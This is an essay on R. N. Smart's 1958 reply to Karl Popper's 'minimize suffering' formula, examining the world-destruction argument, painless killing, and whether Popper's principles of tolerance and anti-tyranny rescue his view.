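# R. N. Smart's "Negative Utilitarianism" (1958) and its reply to Karl Popper

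## What did Popper propose, and who replied to him?

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the only ultimate moral aim is to minimize suffering, and that happiness has no weight of its own. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) suggested replacing the utilitarian slogan "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". The philosopher R. N. Smart (1958) replied in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note in the journal *Mind* that gave the view its name. He argued that the new slogan would oblige a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race to do so.

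### Classical utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the rightness of an act depends on how it affects the well-being of everyone concerned. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that the standard is "not the agent's own happiness, but that of all concerned", and that the agent should be as impartial between himself and others as a benevolent spectator would be. Mill saw no value in sacrifice itself and considered it wasted if it added nothing to total happiness.

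Classical utilitarianism holds that we should maximize happiness minus suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, prefers the label "traditional utilitarianism" and states the theory as the view that an act is right exactly when no available alternative would yield a larger balance of positive over negative well-being. Subtracting suffering from happiness assumes that both lie on a single scale, so that a unit of one cancels a unit of the other. It also assumes that one person's enjoyment can make up for another's pain. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued explicitly that happiness and suffering are symmetrical, according to *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, an unsigned web page.

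Suppose a town can pay for a festival or a clinic, but not both. The festival would give the townspeople 100 units of happiness but leave a few patients with 30 units of suffering. The clinic would end the patients' suffering but give nobody any happiness. A classical utilitarian would choose the festival, because its net value is 70 and the clinic's is zero. Someone whose only aim is to minimize suffering would choose the clinic, even if the festival would produce a million units of happiness, because the festival leaves 30 units of suffering and the clinic leaves none.

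### Popper's two endnotes

Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his work on scientific method. He decided to write *The Open Society* in March 1938, on the day he heard of the invasion of Austria, and worked on it into 1943. The book attacks the intellectual roots of totalitarianism, which Popper traced to Plato, Hegel and Marx. Utilitarianism is a side issue in it, and both passages Smart cites are endnotes. Smart used the second edition (1952). Popper kept revising the book, and the quotations below follow the fourth edition (1962) except where the older wording matters.

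In note 6 to chapter 5, Popper lists what he considers the three most important principles of "humanitarian and equalitarian ethics". The first is tolerance towards all who are not themselves intolerant and do not propagate intolerance. He takes this to imply respect for other people's moral decisions, so long as they do not conflict with tolerance. The second is the recognition that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain". The third is the fight against tyranny, by which he means trying to protect the other principles through legislation and institutions instead of relying on the benevolence of people in power.

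Popper's famous formula expresses his principle about suffering. He would replace the utilitarian "Aim at the greatest amount of happiness for the greatest number" with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or, for short, "Minimize suffering". The longer version is more careful, because "avoidable" excludes suffering that no policy could prevent, and "for all" replaces "the greatest number", which might seem to leave out a minority. Popper adds that the formula can become one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". Its restriction to public policy and its place among other principles both affect whether Smart's reply applies to his view.

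Popper ends the entry by saying that promoting happiness is "in any case much less urgent" than helping those who suffer and trying to prevent suffering. He adds that it has much more to do with matters of taste.

Popper gives a fuller defence in note 2 to chapter 9. He denies that suffering and happiness, or pain and pleasure, are morally symmetrical, and on this point he criticises both the utilitarians' greatest happiness principle and Kant's principle "Promote other people's happiness". His reason is that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no comparable call to increase the happiness of "a man who is doing well anyway". This reason appeals to moral experience, and Popper knew that it would not persuade anyone who did not share that experience. In the 1952 text he called the two principles "fundamentally wrong" on a point that was "not one for rational argument".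 By 1962 he called them only "wrong", and the point "not completely decidable by rational argument". Smart was therefore answering the earlier, less conciliatory version.

In the same note, Popper also criticizes the single scale. If pain is just a negative degree of pleasure, enough pleasure somewhere can always make up for it. He replies that, morally speaking, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and least of all one person's pain by another person's pleasure. One can see why the case of two people troubled him more. A patient who endures an hour of dentistry for later enjoyment gets the benefit himself, but in the festival example the crowd gets the enjoyment while the patients suffer.

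Popper's claim that pleasure can never outweigh pain is stronger than his claim that promoting happiness is much less urgent than relieving pain, and the two are easy to confuse. If promoting happiness is only less urgent, we still have some reason to do it, and that reason might prevail where the suffering at issue is slight, which the stronger claim rules out. Popper asserts both and does not say how they fit together.

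Popper also asks that people share unavoidable suffering as equally as possible, and his example is hunger during an unavoidable food shortage. Two ways of rationing bread might produce the same amount of hunger, one by starving a single village and the other by leaving everyone a little short. We could not choose between them by minimizing total suffering, but Popper's demand about distribution favors the second.

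Popper ends the note by comparing ethics to science. In his work on scientific method, he had argued that scientists make progress by eliminating false theories, not by establishing true ones. He sees "some kind of analogy" in ethics, where it adds to clarity to demand the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness. Smart quotes this sentence near the start of his paper. The analogy is modest and supports less than the earlier claims about pain and pleasure do. Stating our demands negatively may well be clearer, but it does not follow that happiness is worth nothing, just as a doctor who defines her task as removing disease can still think that health is good.

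### The political reasons

Popper prefers the negative formula at least as much for political reasons as for reasons of moral theory. In the note to chapter 5, he warns that the principle "Maximize happiness" seems "apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship". A ruler who sets out to make people happy must first decide what their happiness consists in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes a passage from the second volume of *The Open Society* in which Popper says that such a project invariably leads us to try to impose our own "higher" values on others, in order, as it were, to save their souls. In another passage, quoted in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he proposes that governments should openly make it their business to combat avoidable misery, and should leave efforts to make people happier "in the main, to private initiative".

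In his view, good intentions do not remove the danger. An authoritarian government discourages criticism, so even a well-meaning dictator will not easily hear complaints about his measures, and without complaints he can hardly tell whether they are doing any good. A benevolent ruler also has no reliable way of securing an equally benevolent successor.

These worries are part of Popper's case in chapter 9 against what he calls Utopian engineering. The Utopian planner reasons that rational action needs an aim, so we must first settle our ultimate political aim and draw up a blueprint of the ideal society before we can choose the means of reaching it. Popper thought this reasoning attractive and dangerous. He argued that nobody has the experience needed to predict the effects of rebuilding a whole society at once. The work would take longer than one planner's lifetime, and if his successors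 favoured a different ideal, all the suffering imposed for the original one might have been in vain. He also argued that because there is no rational method for determining the ultimate aim, planners who disagree about it will end up using force.

The alternative is piecemeal engineering, which means reforming one institution at a time and correcting mistakes as they appear. Popper's examples are health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgeting against depressions, and educational reform. The piecemeal reformer looks for "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" and fights those, instead of pursuing its greatest ultimate good. Popper says that people perhaps have no claim to happiness, because there are no institutional means of making a man happy, but that every generation, including the living one, has a claim "not to be made unhappy, where it can be avoided". According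 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insists in *Conjectures and Refutations* that the misery of one generation must not serve as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones.

Popper also thought it much easier to establish that a social evil exists than to reason about an ideal society. Those who suffer can judge for themselves, and others can hardly deny that they would not like to change places with them. But social life is so complicated that few people, if any, could judge a blueprint for the whole of it. A campaign against poverty, unemployment, war or disease may therefore win wide support and allow reasonable compromise, and a democracy can carry it out without violence. Smart conceded that people agree more readily on evils than on goods, and that the negative formula has some advantages as a conservative political principle.

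The negative formula may not always keep politics modest. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* argues that anyone who took the abolition of suffering completely seriously would need a bioengineering programme that covered the whole living world and was more ambitious than anything Popper's Utopians had planned. This is a fair point against the two-word slogan, since a world without suffering is as much a distant ideal as a world of perfect happiness. It has less force against chapter 9, where Popper recommends a piecemeal method and asks the reformer to start from the worst evils at hand. His politics depend on that method as well as on the choice of suffering as the target.

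### Smart and the name

R. N. Smart, who signed the reply from the University of London, was Roderick Ninian Smart (1927–2001), who generally went by his middle name. He had studied classics and philosophy at Oxford and, according to *Who Was Who in Indology*, was Lecturer in History and Philosophy of Religion at London from 1956 to 1961. Lancaster University's *Obituary* describes him as the pioneer of religious studies there and the founding head of the department, and his later reputation has little to do with utilitarianism.

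Readers can easily confuse Ninian Smart with his elder brother, J. J. C. Smart (1920–2012), who taught philosophy in Australia and became one of the best-known defenders of utilitarianism in the twentieth century. The elder Smart also wrote about the negative version, and his paper *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) has the same title as Ninian's. He settles the question of authorship in its opening lines, where he describes the view as one "extracted by my brother Ninian Smart" from some remarks in *The Open Society*.

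There is also confusion over who invented the term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Popper himself named his idea "negative utilitarianism", and the unsigned web page also credits him with the expression, citing note 6 to chapter 5. The expression does not occur in that note or in note 2 to chapter 9. Popper speaks there of replacing a utilitarian formula, and never calls the result a kind of utilitarianism. Smart introduces the term as his own label in his opening paragraph, where he writes "negative utilitarianism (hereafter called NU for short)", and treats it as the position he is replying to. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, a German survey of versions of the view, is more careful than the reference pages and says only that Popper's suggestion "has been called" negative utilitarianism.

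The idea is older than Popper's and R. N. Smart's work, and historians of it often mention the Victorian psychologist Edmund Gurney as a forerunner. But philosophers quickly adopted the name "negative utilitarianism". H. B. Acton and John Watkins held a symposium under that title, and J. J. C. Smart (1973) gave the view a section in his outline of utilitarian ethics in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*.

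## How does Smart's argument work?

Smart's reply to Popper begins with an imaginary case. He admits that the case is fanciful, "though unfortunately much less so than it might have seemed in earlier times", presumably with nuclear weapons in mind. According to Knutsson (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made the argument in 1955 as an objection to his own theory that goods cannot make up for some evils.

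### The ruler and the weapon

The case runs as follows:

1. A ruler controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly.
2. If the ruler leaves the weapon alone, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die in the natural course of events.
3. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering.
4. If our only ultimate aim should be to minimize suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it.
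5. But using it would be wicked.
6. So minimizing suffering should not be our only ultimate aim.

Smart leaves the last step implicit and words his verdict a little more cautiously. He calls negative utilitarianism "unconvincing" when ending life is at issue, and says it allows "certain absurd and even wicked moral judgments".

He also moves quickly from "this would reduce suffering" to "this is the ruler's duty". An act can reduce suffering without being a duty, because some other act might reduce it more. Smart does not mention alternatives such as curing diseases or ending poverty, but he does not need to if we count only human suffering, because the weapon reduces it to zero and no reform can reduce it further. Δημακόπουλος (2021), in *Benevolens vastator mundi*, a Greek article on Smart's argument, reports the objection that, by common sense, reducing pain while keeping humanity is far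 preferable. That is no doubt the common-sense view, but a strict negative utilitarian cannot accept it, since a reformed world with even one headache contains more suffering than an empty one.

The argument works even if there is very little suffering. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought that "suffering" had to mean misery involving actual pain. Otherwise we could redescribe any gain in happiness as the removal of suffering, and say that people set up universities to remove the unhappiness of ignorance. A toothache involves actual pain, so it is enough for the argument. Knutsson describes a version in which the world has become a paradise except for some suffering, possibly mild and brief, and a negative utilitarian would still have to end that world. BLTC Research, which promotes the abolition of suffering through biotechnology, discusses the extreme case, the "Pinprick Argument",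 in which a single pinprick is enough.

R. N. Smart counts only the suffering of those alive on the day of destruction, so denying that we have duties to people who may never exist does not defeat his argument. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later added that the ruler would "prevent infinite future misery". This increases the amount of suffering prevented, but the original argument does not depend on it.

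Suppose, to take an invented example, that 1,000 people are alive and each has 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering ahead. If the ruler does nothing, there will be 100,000 units of happiness and 10,000 units of suffering in total. If he uses the weapon, there will be neither. A negative utilitarian compares 10,000 units of suffering with zero and tells the ruler to use the weapon. A classical utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness, compares a net 90,000 with zero, and tells him not to. Even if each person had only a hundredth of a unit of suffering ahead, the negative utilitarian would compare 10 with zero and give the same advice.

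A milder view might change what the ruler should do. In weighted negative utilitarianism, happiness counts, but each unit of suffering counts for more. With the original numbers, the ruler should hold back as long as a unit of suffering counts for less than ten units of happiness. In lexical negative utilitarianism, happiness matters only between options that contain equal suffering. The ruler's two options contain different amounts of suffering, so he should still destroy.

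Smart calls it "empirically certain" that people would suffer before they died, which is hard to deny. Some of his other assumptions are less secure. People who learned of the plan would suffer terror, although Δημακόπουλος suggests that a ruler who planned alone and in secret would confine this misery to himself. Animals are a bigger problem, because Smart's weapon kills only humans. Δημακόπουλος points out that millions of domestic animals depend on us and would starve, and Knutsson adds that our disappearance would leave room for more suffering wild animals. So if we count animals, Smart is wrong that the weapon is "bound to diminish suffering". He could repair the argument by imagining a more fanciful weapon that painlessly killed every creature capable of pain and stopped any more from evolving.

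### Killing one person at a time

Smart then turns to murder and abortion. A person who dies painlessly escapes his future suffering, and if happiness has no weight, he loses nothing that counts. Smart concludes that painless killing "would be a benefit to the victim". This follows from the principle, since nearly everyone has some pain still to come. Killing him could still be wrong, because a negative utilitarian must also count the suffering of other people. Smart considers their grief, the loss of a breadwinner, and the disorder that would follow if society had no rule against murder.

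Smart answers the point about grief by saying that mourning, as an expression of sympathy for the victim, would be irrational. We should be glad that the dead man need no longer fear "the heat of the sun", a phrase from the funeral song in Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. Smart notes that religious people sometimes come near this attitude, but only because they think the dead person is enjoying the bliss of heaven. His answer about grief is the weakest of his replies. Irrational grief hurts as much as any other kind, so anyone who wants to minimize suffering has to count it. People also mourn for their own sake, as when a widow misses her husband's company. If a man has 10 units of suffering ahead and his death would cause his family 30, a negative utilitarian must spare him, even if the family's reasons for grieving are confused.

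Smart answers the worries about breadwinners and disorder together. A society without any rule against murder might well become chaotic and miserable, so a negative utilitarian has good reason to want one, but no reason to want a rule without exceptions. "Controlled murder would be quite all right", Smart writes, and he imagines the state administering a system of licences. His example is the painless killing of children, which he compares to the humane disposal of unwanted kittens, provided that it does not upset the balance of the population. The example suits his purpose because an unwanted baby supports nobody, may have nobody to mourn it, and cannot fear being killed under a licence. Licensing the killing of adults would probably frighten a great many people, so how widely a negative utilitarian could grant licences depends on facts about fear and public order, which Smart does not examine.

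A negative utilitarian can object to a painless murder only because of the suffering it causes people other than the victim. She cannot object simply because he wanted to live or had good years ahead of him. The ruler's case is stronger than the case of a single murder because when everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve, go hungry or riot.

Smart says that abortion would be right on the same grounds if medical research could discover a harmless method. He was writing nine years before Britain's Abortion Act and could expect many readers to count this against the theory, though many readers today would not. But the principle can also require abortion, which people who defend a woman's right to choose would reject too. Knutsson defines negative utilitarianism as the view that an act is right exactly when no available alternative would result in less suffering. It would therefore be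 wrong to continue a pregnancy if an abortion would harm nobody and spare the child some future pain, and the birth would not reduce anyone else's suffering, even if the child would have had a very happy life.

Finally, Smart argues that the killing need not be painless. He says the toothache and illness in a man's future will usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". A negative utilitarian would compare the pain of dying now with all the pain of the remaining life, including the pain of dying later. If the ruler's weapon caused each of the 1,000 people 5 units of pain, it would still halve the total, from 10,000 units to 5,000. At more than 10 units each, it would increase the total, and a negative utilitarian would oppose using it. Smart is right to say only that painful methods "might be justifiable", because the answer depends on how much the method hurts and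 how much suffering it prevents.

Later critics have emphasized violence more than Smart did. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)". Knutsson complains that such phrases make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. Smart's main case avoids this complaint because we recoil from what his ruler does even though it causes no pain.

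### Smart's preferred alternative

Smart thinks that classical utilitarianism, which he calls "positive utilitarianism", handles these cases better. A classical utilitarian can condemn the ruler by pointing to the happiness "likely to be found in a great number of the lives destroyed". The same reason applies to a single murder, since the victim loses whatever happiness he had ahead of him. This defence of classical utilitarianism works only if the lives contain enough happiness, and Smart says only that many of them probably do.

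Smart adds that the classical principle already does much of what the negative one was meant to do. Making a man happy does not make torture hurt him appreciably less, but torturing someone, "especially one of tender years", may well make him less happy. Anyone trying to maximize happiness would therefore have a reason to prevent torture. This objection to torture is indirect, and it fails for a dying man who has no happiness left to lose. The difficulty arises because Smart uses the bare slogan "Maximise happiness". Classical utilitarians usually subtract suffering from happiness, which makes the dying man's pain count directly.

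In a footnote, Smart suggests another reason for condemning the ruler. Conscious experience may be "so remarkable in itself" that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", an expression he takes from South Sea Pidgin. He thinks this reason is "perhaps less easily fitted into a utilitarian pattern" and that the metaphysics of the feeling are odd. He does not say why, but one obvious puzzle is that if the ruler uses the weapon, the unborn will never exist, so it is hard to say who has been deprived.

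For a utilitarian who counts only happiness and suffering, a moment of experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant is worth nothing, however remarkable it is that anyone has experiences at all. A utilitarian could avoid this problem by adding consciousness to the list of goods. J. J. C. Smart describes "ideal" utilitarians, such as G. E. Moore, who value some states of mind apart from their pleasantness. But "maximize happiness" would then no longer describe the whole theory.

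Thomas Nagel later defended a similar idea, arguing that experience itself adds value to a life, so a life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones. Other philosophers reply that only the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience has value. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, finds no consensus on what makes consciousness ethically significant, and proposes that it matters because it makes a being capable of faring well or badly. If so, consciousness could matter a great deal without every conscious moment being good, so the proposal would not by itself prove Smart's footnote right.

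### What the judgement of wickedness can prove

Smart says that we should "assuredly" regard the ruler's act as wicked, but he does not argue for this judgement. If he is right about what the principle implies, we cannot consistently accept both the principle and the judgement. But we could restore consistency by giving up either one. A convinced negative utilitarian can keep the principle and conclude that the ruler ought to use the weapon.

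J. J. C. Smart doubted that many people would accept negative utilitarianism once they saw its consequences, but allowed that someone who found the principle attractive enough could still hold on to it. He had once been inclined to treat objections to his own utilitarianism in the same way, and to say "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He argued that in science, observations are more firmly based than the theories they test, but it is not obvious that our feelings about particular cases deserve more trust than our general moral attitudes. He admitted that he also had some tendency to feel the opposite.

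Many moral philosophers handle such conflicts by what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that even our firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points", which we may revise in response to argument. Rawls wanted to start from judgements that people make when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose. Smart's judgement mostly meets these conditions, since the case is simple and few of us hesitate over it. We may not be disinterested, because the weapon would kill us too, but if we imagine a ruler doing the same on a distant planet, his act seems no better.

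A negative utilitarian might argue that the judgement is unreliable. Knutsson, in an appendix omitted from the published paper, discusses the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's claim that evolution gave us an emotional reluctance to kill by direct physical force, which makes some of our intuitions about killing unreliable. This explanation hardly applies to a ruler who uses a weapon from a distance. Knutsson also considers the worry that we cannot grasp the huge numbers involved, and answers that such cases can be described with fewer beings and ordinary levels of well-being.

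Surveys give some evidence of how widely people share Smart's judgement. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each, between 66 and 70 per cent said that human extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said that it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants thought painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered both bad. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, let 183 Americans choose only between "bad" and "not bad", 78 per cent chose "bad". These questions were about extinction as an outcome, but Smart's judgement is about the act of killing everyone. Someone who regards extinction as neither good nor bad can still think that act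 wicked, so agreement with Smart is probably wider than these figures suggest.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to the principle itself. They asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the others as unhappy as if they were being tortured, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed. The average answer was about 76 per cent. On the strict negative view, even one unhappy person would make the world worse than no world. Because torture may be more intense than falling in love, another study used a scale from −100 to +100, and the average for the two extremes was 72 per cent. Most people seem to give happiness some weight, though apparently less than suffering. This suggests that strict negative utilitarianism is likely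 to be unpopular, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

The word "wicked" also does not distinguish the act from the person who does it. J. J. C. Smart discusses a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill hundreds. Even if the sheriff did the right thing by utilitarian standards, he says, we should probably dislike and fear him, because anyone tough enough to do it would be dangerous. A negative utilitarian could similarly argue that we are reacting to the ruler's character. But the argument requires only the judgment that the ruler should leave the weapon alone, whatever sort of man he is, and most of us accept that.

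We can judge the ruler's act wrong and reject negative utilitarianism without knowing why the act is wrong. Smart's explanation is that the victims lose happiness. Another is that almost none of them agreed to die, which would make the act wrong even if most of their lives contained more misery than happiness. The case counts against negative utilitarianism on either explanation, but it supports classical utilitarianism only on Smart's.

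## Does the argument refute Popper?

Near the end of *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart admits that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper. Popper also has principles about tolerance and tyranny, which Smart shortens to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who kills everyone without asking them is presumably intolerant, tyrannical or both, so Popper can condemn him without giving up "Minimize suffering".

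### Smart's answer on tolerance and tyranny

Smart thinks that the two extra principles cannot save Popper. He argues that they are "capable of relatively straightforward justification", so they are not principles in the sense that "Minimize suffering" is. Tyranny, for example, "leads to misery in the long run" even if one generation of tyrants is benevolent. For tolerance he writes only "etc.", but a similar argument is easy to supply, since persecution hurts its victims and provokes reprisals. On this view, we resist tyrants because tyranny causes suffering, so "No tyranny" is just one application of "Minimize suffering".

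But if the ruler in Smart's example kills everyone, there will be no long run in which a successor might abuse his powers or subjects might suffer under him. The usual reason for resisting tyrants therefore doesn't apply to him.

Smart then allows, for the sake of argument, that tolerance and the ban on tyranny are independent principles. They then conflict with minimizing suffering, and he says that if we take minimizing suffering seriously, "surely we should over-ride the other principles". The ruler would be "truly the saviour of mankind" and, Smart adds, of the animals too. The paper ends with the grim joke that a sincere negative utilitarian can find a new meaning in the saying that those whom the gods love die young.

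### Can we derive the other principles?

Smart assumes that a principle is not basic if we can justify it by its effects on suffering. But a principle may be basic even if it also reduces suffering. Keeping promises is useful, but many people think we should keep a promise to a dying friend even if nobody would ever learn that we had broken it. Popper could likewise oppose tyranny both because it causes misery and because of how it treats people.

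J. J. C. Smart disagreed with his brother about whether Popper's principle of resisting tyranny follows from minimizing suffering. In the 1973 version of "An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics", he says it is hard to see how Popper's other two principles "could be deduced from the negative utilitarian principle", since that principle would have us approve of a tyrannical but benevolent world-exploder. He concludes that Popper is probably not a utilitarian, and so not a negative utilitarian either. Ninian discusses the same case, but he thinks the misery that tyranny causes explains why we should resist it "under normal circumstances", and that this explanation fails when the ruler destroys everyone.

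Ninian Smart and Popper seem to have different things in mind. As with murder, a negative utilitarian has good reason to want a general rule against tyranny, but not one without exceptions. J. J. C. Smart makes the general point elsewhere in the "Outline", where he calls it "rule worship" to keep a generally beneficial rule when breaking it would do more good. A negative utilitarian who opposed tyranny only because it causes suffering would have to make an exception for the world-exploder. So Ninian shows how a negative utilitarian could account for most of what Popper says about tyranny, but he doesn't show that Popper accounted for it that way.

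Popper's wording gives Ninian some support. Popper describes the fight against tyranny as "the attempt to safeguard the other principles". A safeguard is a means, and once everyone is dead there is nothing left to protect. The Center for Reducing Suffering reads the passage this way in its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, calling the fight "purely instrumental". But one of those principles is tolerance, which Popper takes to require respect for other people's moral decisions. The moment he uses the weapon, the ruler overrides the decision of everyone who wants to go on living. This objection does not depend on long-run effects, and Popper does not say in the note that intolerance is wrong only because it causes suffering.

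### Must minimizing suffering win?

If tolerance is a principle in its own right, Smart's argument depends on his claim that reducing suffering should take priority when the two conflict, which he supports only with the word "surely". Popper never ranks his three principles. A pluralist, who recognizes several basic moral principles, can take each seriously without always giving priority to the same one. W. D. Ross, for example, thought that we have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and must judge which is weightier when they conflict.

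J. J. C. Smart rejected Ross's theory, but he admitted that some similar views are hard to argue against. He singled out "a restrained deontology" that adds principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian one. (Deontology holds that some acts are right or wrong apart from their consequences.) Popper's position looks much like this, especially since he also wants people to share unavoidable suffering equally.

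R. N. Smart could still reply that too much suffering is at stake for tolerance to prevail. Suppose again that 1,000 people are alive and each has 10 units of suffering ahead. By killing them all against their will, the ruler prevents 10,000 units, or 10 for each person he kills. A larger population would not change this ratio, but a longer future would. If 99 more such generations would have followed, he would prevent a million units, or 1,000 for each person he kills. A pluralist who thinks that enough suffering can outweigh tolerance should find this troubling, at least if she counts the suffering of people not yet born. She could avoid the difficulty by holding that no reduction in suffering justifies killing everyone against their will, a view that Popper does not state but could adopt.

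The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks that Popper did, in effect, rank his principles. He wrote that all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering, which the Center takes to imply that suffering has "unrivaled moral priority". But urgency concerns what we should attend to first. A fireman's most urgent task is to put out the fire, but he still must not steal from the house. The rule against stealing limits what he may do, even though it isn't urgent. Tolerance could limit the fight against suffering in the same way.

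The lack of a ranking also causes trouble in ordinary politics. In *Values and Reason*, a chapter on Popper's ethics, Shearmur (1996) complains that Popper combines negative utilitarianism with individual autonomy without saying what to do when they conflict. Shearmur would put individual liberty first, because Popper agreed with Kant that every individual is an end in himself. That priority would condemn Smart's ruler, but Shearmur thinks it would also undermine much of what Popper wanted governments to do. People might reasonably prefer to spend a pay rise on a bicycle for a nephew, or on recordings of Beethoven's symphonies, rather than on relieving suffering, and Shearmur is unsure on what basis the state may take the money from them.

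A follower of Popper would therefore have to explain why liberty should take priority over the fight against suffering when a ruler wants to kill everyone, but not when a government wants to tax them. The obvious answer is that killing people takes far more from them than taxing them does. That is sensible, but it requires us to weigh the principles against each other, and Popper does not tell us how.

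### Popper on ends and means

The closest Popper comes to discussing a choice like the ruler's is in note 6 to chapter 9, where he asks whether a good end can justify bad means. His examples are lying to a sick man to set his mind at rest, keeping a people in ignorance to make them happy, and starting a long and bloody civil war to establish a world of peace and beauty.

Popper first asks how far we may assume that the means will lead to the end. The means come first, so we can usually be surer of the harm they do than of the benefit that is supposed to follow. He thinks we have a moral duty to be sceptical about our causal theories, especially when acting on them does immediate harm. A person who feels certain may be suppressing his doubts, and this matters more the greater the evil he is prepared to do.

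Smart's example leaves little room for this kind of doubt. The weapon kills instantly, so human suffering ends at once and there is no remote benefit that might fail to arrive. An actual ruler could not have tested the weapon on the whole of humanity, and if it caused pain or left survivors, nobody could undo the damage. This is a very good reason never to let anyone act on the argument, but it does not answer the argument, because Smart is asking what the principle would require if the weapon worked.

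Popper says that even when we are sure of the causal connection, we have to choose the lesser of two evils, as when we cut off a man's limb to save his life. He doubts that Marxists who believe a violent revolution would cause far less suffering than capitalism can measure the suffering on either side. He asks whether they have looked for other means that would achieve more with less suffering, and whether we can "condemn one generation to suffer for the sake of later generations".

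Smart's ruler does not do this, since the living do not suffer and nobody comes after them. Another remark in Popper's note applies better to the ruler. Popper sees "a great difference" between sacrificing oneself for the sake of others and sacrificing others, or oneself and others, for some such end. The ruler sacrifices himself and everybody else. Popper does not say that this is always wrong, but he would have no reason to draw the distinction if only the amount of suffering mattered.

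Popper's examples in the note also suggest that he recognized evils other than suffering. A comforting lie need not hurt the sick man, and ignorance is supposed to make the people happy, yet Popper treats both as bad means that need justification. He could say the same about painless killing. But he ends the note by telling us to balance "the total results" of one course of action against those of another, as far as we can foresee them, and a utilitarian could agree with that. So Popper could object to the ruler's act on grounds other than suffering, but the note doesn't show that he would forbid it whatever the results.

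### A political rule of thumb

J. J. C. Smart rejected negative utilitarianism as an ultimate principle, but he thought that "worry about removing misery rather than about promoting happiness" had much to recommend it as "a subordinate rule of thumb". He argued that we can usually do most for people by removing their miseries and that, as R. N. Smart had conceded, we agree more readily on evils than on goods. Mill and Bentham might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache.

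If "Minimize suffering" is only a rule of thumb, it doesn't require anyone to destroy the world, because we can drop it whenever it works against the purpose for which we adopted it. Suppose a charity can either cure a woman's toothache, which would give her 50 units of well-being, or give a contented man a concert ticket worth 5. The rule favours the cure, and so does classical utilitarianism. But if the charity could give tickets to 20 contented people for the same money, the tickets would be worth 100 units in total, and a classical utilitarian would set the rule aside. Popper presumably would not, because he denies that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Reading the principle as a rule of thumb therefore protects it from R. N. Smart's objection, but gives up the moral asymmetry that led Popper to propose it.

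Popper once called his proposal "this modified Utilitarianism", in a passage from *Conjectures and Refutations* that a Korean blogger, icarus5000, reproduces in *통치자의 과제와 철학자의 과제*. This counts somewhat against J. J. C. Smart's view that Popper was probably not a utilitarian. But Popper proposes an aim for public policy there, and a government can adopt that aim without believing that an act is right whenever it reduces suffering.

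J. J. C. Smart came back to the question in his own *Negative Utilitarianism* (1989). He appealed to the principle of charity, which tells us not to attribute an unreasonable view to an author if we can find a better reading. He wrote that this principle should prevent us from taking Popper for a negative utilitarian in Ninian Smart's sense. Even if minimizing suffering was a fundamental axiom for Popper, he had at least two other principles, and as a negative utilitarian he would have been "a singularly muddle headed one".

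This is fair to Popper, but if pain can never be outweighed by pleasure, he cannot condemn the ruler for depriving the victims of the happiness they would have enjoyed, as R. N. Smart does. Popper has to rely instead on tolerance, the ban on tyranny, or some other value.

### The 1963 symposium and Popper's reply

Acton and Watkins (1963) discussed negative utilitarianism at greater length than R. N. Smart's note had, in *Symposium*, a pair of papers for the Aristotelian Society. According to J. J. C. Smart, both rejected the view that his brother had extracted from Popper. But Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, did not reject it entirely. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites his description of himself as a "sort of negative utilitarian".

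An AI-generated abstract of the symposium mentions a modified principle, on which relieving suffering takes priority over increasing happiness, and a distinction between inflicting harm and alleviating existing suffering. The distinction might help answer the world-exploder objection, because the exploder does something to people instead of merely failing to help them. But it helps only if a painless death is a harm, which a strict negative utilitarian cannot say.

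Popper may have answered Smart. Toby Ord says he did so in an addendum to the second volume of *The Open Society*, but the Center for Reducing Suffering, which quotes Ord's account, disputes it. According to Ord, Popper supposed that Smart's conclusion would follow if "Minimize suffering" were a criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. Ord adds that Popper meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy.

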